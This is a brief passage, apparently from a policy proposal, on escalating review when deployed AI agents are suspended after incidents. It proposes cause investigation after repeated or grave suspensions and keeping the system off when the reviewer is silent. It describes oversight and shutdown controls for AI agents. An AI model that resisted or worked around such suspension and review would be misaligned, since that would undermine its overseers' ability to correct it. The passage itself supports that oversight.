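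If an agent is suspended again during that provisional period, the company should have to identify the cause before another trial, because an agent with a normal incident rate will rarely be suspended twice in quick succession. For the gravest harms, the company should have to identify the cause after the first suspension, and the system should stay off if the reviewer does not respond.
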